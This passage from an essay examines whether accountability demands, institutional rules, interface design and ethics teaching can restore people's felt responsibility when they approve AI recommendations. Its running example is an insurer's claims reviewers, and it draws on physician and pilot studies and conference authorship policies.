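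When people dispute whether anyone has a duty, calling the failure to recognise it a gap assumes that the critics are right. Researchers who want to measure how many developers fail to recognise their obligations would do better to start with duties that few people reject. On almost any view, a developer who knows that the software drops doctors' letters should tell the insurer. Whether the developer should also refuse to supply an insurer that gives its reviewers 72 seconds a claim is far more debatable.

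## Whether rules, design or training can restore felt responsibility

An insurer can write a duty into a contract, but the person who signs it may still not feel that the duty is theirs. Khomkhunsorn concludes that an inner sense of responsibility "cannot be externally mandated", and it is true that nobody can feel responsible on command. But he does not claim that nothing outside a person can produce the feeling, since the education and better-designed systems he recommends also come from outside. The practical question is which outside measures make people feel more responsible, and whether those people then act better. Most studies have measured only the feeling or only the conduct.

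### Having to justify one's work

The simplest measure is to tell people that they will have to justify what they did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000. Students worked with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors than those who didn't expect to justify anything. Expecting to justify another part of the task, such as their speed, did not help in the same way. These results don't show whether the students felt more responsible.

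What people are accountable for therefore matters as much as whether they are accountable. NaviHealth's staff were accountable for how closely patients' stays matched the algorithm's prediction, which gave them a reason to follow it. A claims reviewer who had to justify every decision to reject the system's recommendation, but never a decision to accept it, would also have a reason to follow the system.

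Later experiments have also found that accountability affects behaviour. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, also measured something closer to felt responsibility, which was how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. Forty people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. Expecting an interview changed how much people shared and how many points they and the partner scored, but the two groups did not differ significantly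 in how prepared they felt. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference, and someone can feel unprepared for an interview because they take it seriously.

Professionals may respond differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights in computerised cockpits. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did better, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

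The study of pilots measured both feeling and behaviour. It is the best evidence in this group for Khomkhunsorn's view, because demanding that pilots account for their work had no effect, while pilots who felt more accountable did better work. However, the researchers looked for this link only after seeing no effect in their main comparison. They also did not control who felt accountable, so careful pilots may be more likely both to check the automation and to say that they feel accountable. The outside demand may have had no effect because pilots, unlike students in a laboratory, already answer to their airline, the regulator and their passengers, so one more person asking questions adds little.

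According to Wilkins, a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know the audience's views. If reviewers know that the manager questioning them wants more denials, the easiest way to prepare for the questions is to deny more claims.

### Physicians under four arrangements

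A 2026 trial tested whether it matters how an institution divides responsibility between a professional and an AI. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks and analysed the results of the other 96. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physicians gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. They could change their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

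One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, with reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had none of these arrangements. The table's last column shows the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where smaller is better.

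| Arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Khomkhunsorn could take this as support, but the statement may have told them nothing new, because physicians usually are fully responsible and the control group probably assumed that they were. Sharing responsibility equally left physicians much more confident than they should have been. They were also less accurate, but that could be due to chance.

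The reminders helped, but they may not have worked by making people feel more responsible. Liu and Wu measured behaviour and confidence, not felt responsibility. A reminder also interrupts people at a useful moment, and a message that said only "please look again" might have worked as well. Physicians who saw the reminders got more diagnoses right than the control group but claimed less of the credit for them. Credit for a success is not the same as responsibility for a mistake, but these physicians seem to have done better without regarding the diagnoses as more their own.

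The method would not have helped the claims reviewer, because it is triggered when the person and the system disagree, and the reviewer has formed no view of the claim when the recommendation appears. The insurer would need another trigger, such as a doctor's letter that is in the file but not mentioned in the summary. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start to ignore the reminders over time, and the reviewer sees 400 cases a day, compared with ten in total for each physician in their study.

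### Requiring people to explain the work they sign

Institutions can also require people to show that they can answer for their work before accepting it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying this for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives as the reason that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The programme committee worried that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

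Every paper must therefore come with a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it overcomes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but require a human author to appear on screen and give the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

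The preprint server arXiv has taken a different approach. Maruccia (2026) reports that anyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. Authors who leave in clear traces of unchecked AI output, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes, face a one-year ban. This is ordinary liability, and an author can meet the rule by proofreading carefully. STOC's *Call for Papers* also makes authors responsible for what they submit, but the video requires them to understand it as well.

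An author can still understand a proof without feeling responsible for it. A lecturer can explain Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without feeling that it is hers, and an author could do the same with a proof that an AI found. But the video could remove one obstacle to answering for one's work, which is forgetting how it goes. An author who has to give a half-hour talk has a strong reason to remember, unlike the many computing students who soon forgot the code they had produced with ChatGPT. It is not yet known whether the rule works. The committee calls its policies experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027. Even then, better talks would show that authors had learned to explain their papers, but would not show whether they felt more responsible for them.

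The insurer could not ask for a talk on every denial, but it could pick three of each day's denials at random and ask the reviewer to explain them from the patients' files, without the system's summary. A reviewer who did not know which three would be picked would have a reason to read all the files. But at 400 claims a day, the reviewer would not have time to read them all and would probably fail most of the checks.

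### The tracing condition

Design can address that problem by changing what the person is able to do. Khomkhunsorn's main proposal comes from the theory of meaningful human control, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. His argument about blame used the theory's tracking condition, which requires the whole system to respond to human reasons. The theory's tracing condition requires that someone can connect what the system does to a suitable human. Designers have to meet this condition before anything goes wrong, so it differs from tracing a drunk driver's fault to an earlier choice.

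In practice, an organisation could check the tracing condition in four steps:

1. List the people who design, run or use the system.
2. Ask which of them know enough about what the system can do and where it fails.
3. Ask which of those people also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does, and are capable of filling that role.
4. If nobody passes both tests, change the system or the jobs around it until somebody does.

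The claims system fails at the second step. The developers know that the summaries leave out some documents, but may not know that a reviewer has only 72 seconds to notice. The managers know the pace, but may think the summaries are complete. The reviewer knows how rushed the work is, but not what is missing from the screen. Together they know enough to prevent the wrongful denial, but no one person does.

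Suppose the insurer lists on each screen the documents that the summary leaves out, trains reviewers on the system's known mistakes, and cuts the load to 60 claims a day. Reviewers would have eight minutes per claim and know where to look. If they also understood that patients could rightly ask them to explain a denial, they would meet both tests. Alternatively, the insurer could keep the current pace and make a manager the suitable person, with regular error reports and the power to stop the system, since the condition requires only one such person. But the insurer should then stop presenting the reviewer's signature as a safeguard.

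Khomkhunsorn hopes that meeting the condition will also reconnect people with their responsibilities and make them experience the outcomes as their own. Nobody has tested this. His version of the second test also requires people to be motivated and willing to fulfil their duties, which is part of what the remedy is supposed to produce. An organisation with indifferent reviewers would fail the test without learning how to make them care. The condition is more useful for deciding who ought to feel responsible than for producing the feeling. Khomkhunsorn himself describes the theory as a way to "work around (not solve)" the problem.

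### A real choice and a judgment of one's own

One smaller design change that aims more directly at the feeling of responsibility is to keep a real choice open, since people in the drone-oversight experiment felt less responsible when the AI left them only one option. But the choice has to make a difference. For the claims reviewer, a button marked "ask the doctor for more information" would be a real alternative only if pressing it did not count against a daily target.

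Another idea is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This is appealing because people who have already decided have their own reasons, which felt ownership is supposed to involve, and can notice when the AI disagrees. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues propose this safeguard in *Unveiling the hidden layer* but did not test it. Everyone in their experiment and in the trial with physicians gave an initial judgment, so neither study can show what difference this step makes.

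Both do show that committing to a judgment first is not enough by itself. Physicians who shared responsibility equally with the developers had committed themselves to a diagnosis first, and half of their final diagnoses were still wrong. The step also takes time. A reviewer who has to judge a claim before seeing the recommendation must read the file, so the insurer loses most of the time it bought the software to save. The insurer could require this for a random sample of claims, so that reviewers would at least learn how often they and the system differ.

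### When explanations shift responsibility to the machine

Explanations are the most popular design remedy for opacity and ought to help people connect a decision to reasons. Matschak and colleagues found signs that explanations can also make the machine seem more responsible. In their online experiment, published in 2026, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of its recommendations were wrong.

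Over the twelve tasks, participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation about once on average, and corrected a wrong answer by following the AI only 0.6 times. Afterwards they rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome, but they did not rate their own responsibility.

People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat easier to understand. People who found it easier to understand also held it more responsible, and those who held it more responsible were more likely to give up a correct answer. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations, by making the system easier to understand, help people resist bad advice but also make the system look like a competent decision-maker that can carry the responsibility.

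The experiment does not establish the whole causal chain. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how well people felt they understood the AI. Seeing an explanation correlated at only 0.10 with holding the AI responsible, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. People also gave their ratings after the tasks, so having followed the AI may have led them to call it responsible.

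This is weak evidence that explanations reduce felt responsibility, and no evidence that they restore it. Matschak and colleagues suggest a message telling users that the final decision remains theirs, but they did not test this idea either. The physicians who read that they were fully responsible did no better than the control group, so a standing message like this may achieve little.

### Shared responsibilization

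Some philosophers think people should take on responsibility together, without waiting to feel it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) begins with a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

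Lang and colleagues think the radiologist is not to blame for following the more accurate judge, but they argue that he and others should still take responsibility for parts of what happened. They call this responsibilizing the gap, and they divide the task among the people best placed to do each part. The last column applies their division to the claims system.

| Responsibility | Who takes it on | In the claims case |
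|---|---|---|
| Anticipating the system's errors | Developers and their company | Test whether summaries lose important documents |
| Explaining its recommendations | Clinicians and their institution | Tell the patient why the insurer relied on the system |
| Answering for harm afterwards | Clinicians and their institution | Apologise, reverse the denial and cover the costs |
| Preventing a repetition | Developers and their company | Make the summaries include doctors' letters |

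Lang and colleagues draw on Kiener's view that people can take on answerability at will, but argue that refusing any responsibility would be wrong, though not blameworthy. The developers built an opaque system, and the hospital and its staff chose to use it, knowing that it would sometimes fail in ways nobody could foresee or explain. Lang and colleagues borrow the term "forced supererogation" from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen for such cases, in which the only way to avoid doing wrong is to do something especially praiseworthy.

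An obvious objection is that this is unfair to the radiologist, who would arguably have been wrong to ignore a system more accurate than he is and now bears a burden for having followed it. Lang and colleagues reply that the burden is much smaller because several people share it, and that all of them accepted it when they adopted the system. The first point is reasonable. The second holds for the developers and the hospital's managers, but a radiologist may have had no say in the purchase, and the claims reviewer certainly had none.

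Another difficulty is what people would be promising. Lang and colleagues think the gaps arise because nobody can explain an opaque system's diagnosis, and that people can only have duties they are able to fulfil. Clinicians cannot make an explanation possible by volunteering to give one. In the apology Lang and colleagues write for the radiologist, he instead explains that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes and believed he was sparing the patient surgery. The duty should probably be to give this kind of account, which he can do honestly.

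Whether taking responsibility in this way makes people feel responsible is also untested. Lang and colleagues expect that clinicians who do so will refuse to become complacent or treat their decisions as rubber stamps. But if the practice became routine, it could have the opposite effect. Staff whose hospital gave them a standard apology to read out would soon be taking responsibility in words without feeling it.

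### What ethics teaching has achieved

Khomkhunsorn sees education as the most promising remedy because he thinks responsibility is a skill people acquire by practice. He wants courses that combine ethics with technical work and use realistic cases, and he wants them offered to users and schoolchildren as well as developers. In a study he cites, most of the 40 technology developers wanted to learn more about ethics but found stand-alone lectures uninspiring and preferred practical work with a mentor.

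He cites two evaluations of such teaching. Vakkuri and colleagues (2019) had five groups of computer science students design an innovation using a nine-step method for making and justifying ethical decisions. Khomkhunsorn reports that the method made students think more about transparency and feel more responsible, but did not seem to give them a lasting motivation of their own. Kopec and colleagues (2023) evaluated an exercise in AI-related courses at Northeastern University in which students analyse the values built into a design. Students' moral attitudes improved, particularly towards ethical responsibility.

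The study by Vakkuri and colleagues is some evidence against the strongest version of Khomkhunsorn's claim, because the students were required to use the method and this apparently made them feel more responsible, at least for a time. The study fits better with the weaker claim that an order can't make people feel responsible, but the right kind of work can encourage the feeling.

Neither evaluation shows that the teaching changes what people do at work. Five groups is a very small sample, and all of them had to use the method, so there was no comparison group. The Northeastern results are about attitudes, and students who have just done an ethics exercise know which attitudes their teachers hope to see. Both studies also involved future developers, not people who approve an AI's recommendations all day. Khomkhunsorn acknowledges that there is little research on which teaching methods work.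 A more useful study would train a random half of an insurer's reviewers and developers, then six months later ask everyone how responsible they felt and count the files they had opened and the faults they had reported.

### Feeling more responsible with no more control

Such a study would also need to record whether people could act on what they had learned. Suppose the insurer sends its reviewers to an ethics workshop, puts "the final decision is yours" on every screen and has them sign a pledge to patients. Their average rating of their own responsibility rises from 3 to 6 out of 7, but they still have 72 seconds for each claim, and the summaries still leave out doctors' letters. If responsibility depends on having time, information, authority and a real alternative, the reviewers' original ratings were roughly accurate and their new ones are too high.

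Patients would be no safer, and reviewers who blamed themselves would be slower to complain about the workload. The insurer might well call the pledges a success anyway, and it could produce them in court if a patient sued. A remedy that only makes reviewers feel more responsible can therefore be worse than none, because it makes the arrangement look fixed.

The risk is smallest with remedies that change what people can do. Cutting the reviewers' workload and listing the missing documents would help patients even if the reviewers felt no more responsible than before. Douer and Meyer's experiments suggest that those changes might also restore some of the feeling of responsibility without any workshop. The European Union's AI Act rightly requires employers to give overseers training and authority, but overseers also need enough time to use them.

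Training and reminders make more sense once people have that control. A reviewer with eight minutes for each claim and a list of the missing documents can still sign without looking, out of habit or indifference. If training or reminders lead that reviewer to feel more responsible and open the files, the feeling matches the control the reviewer has, and patients benefit.
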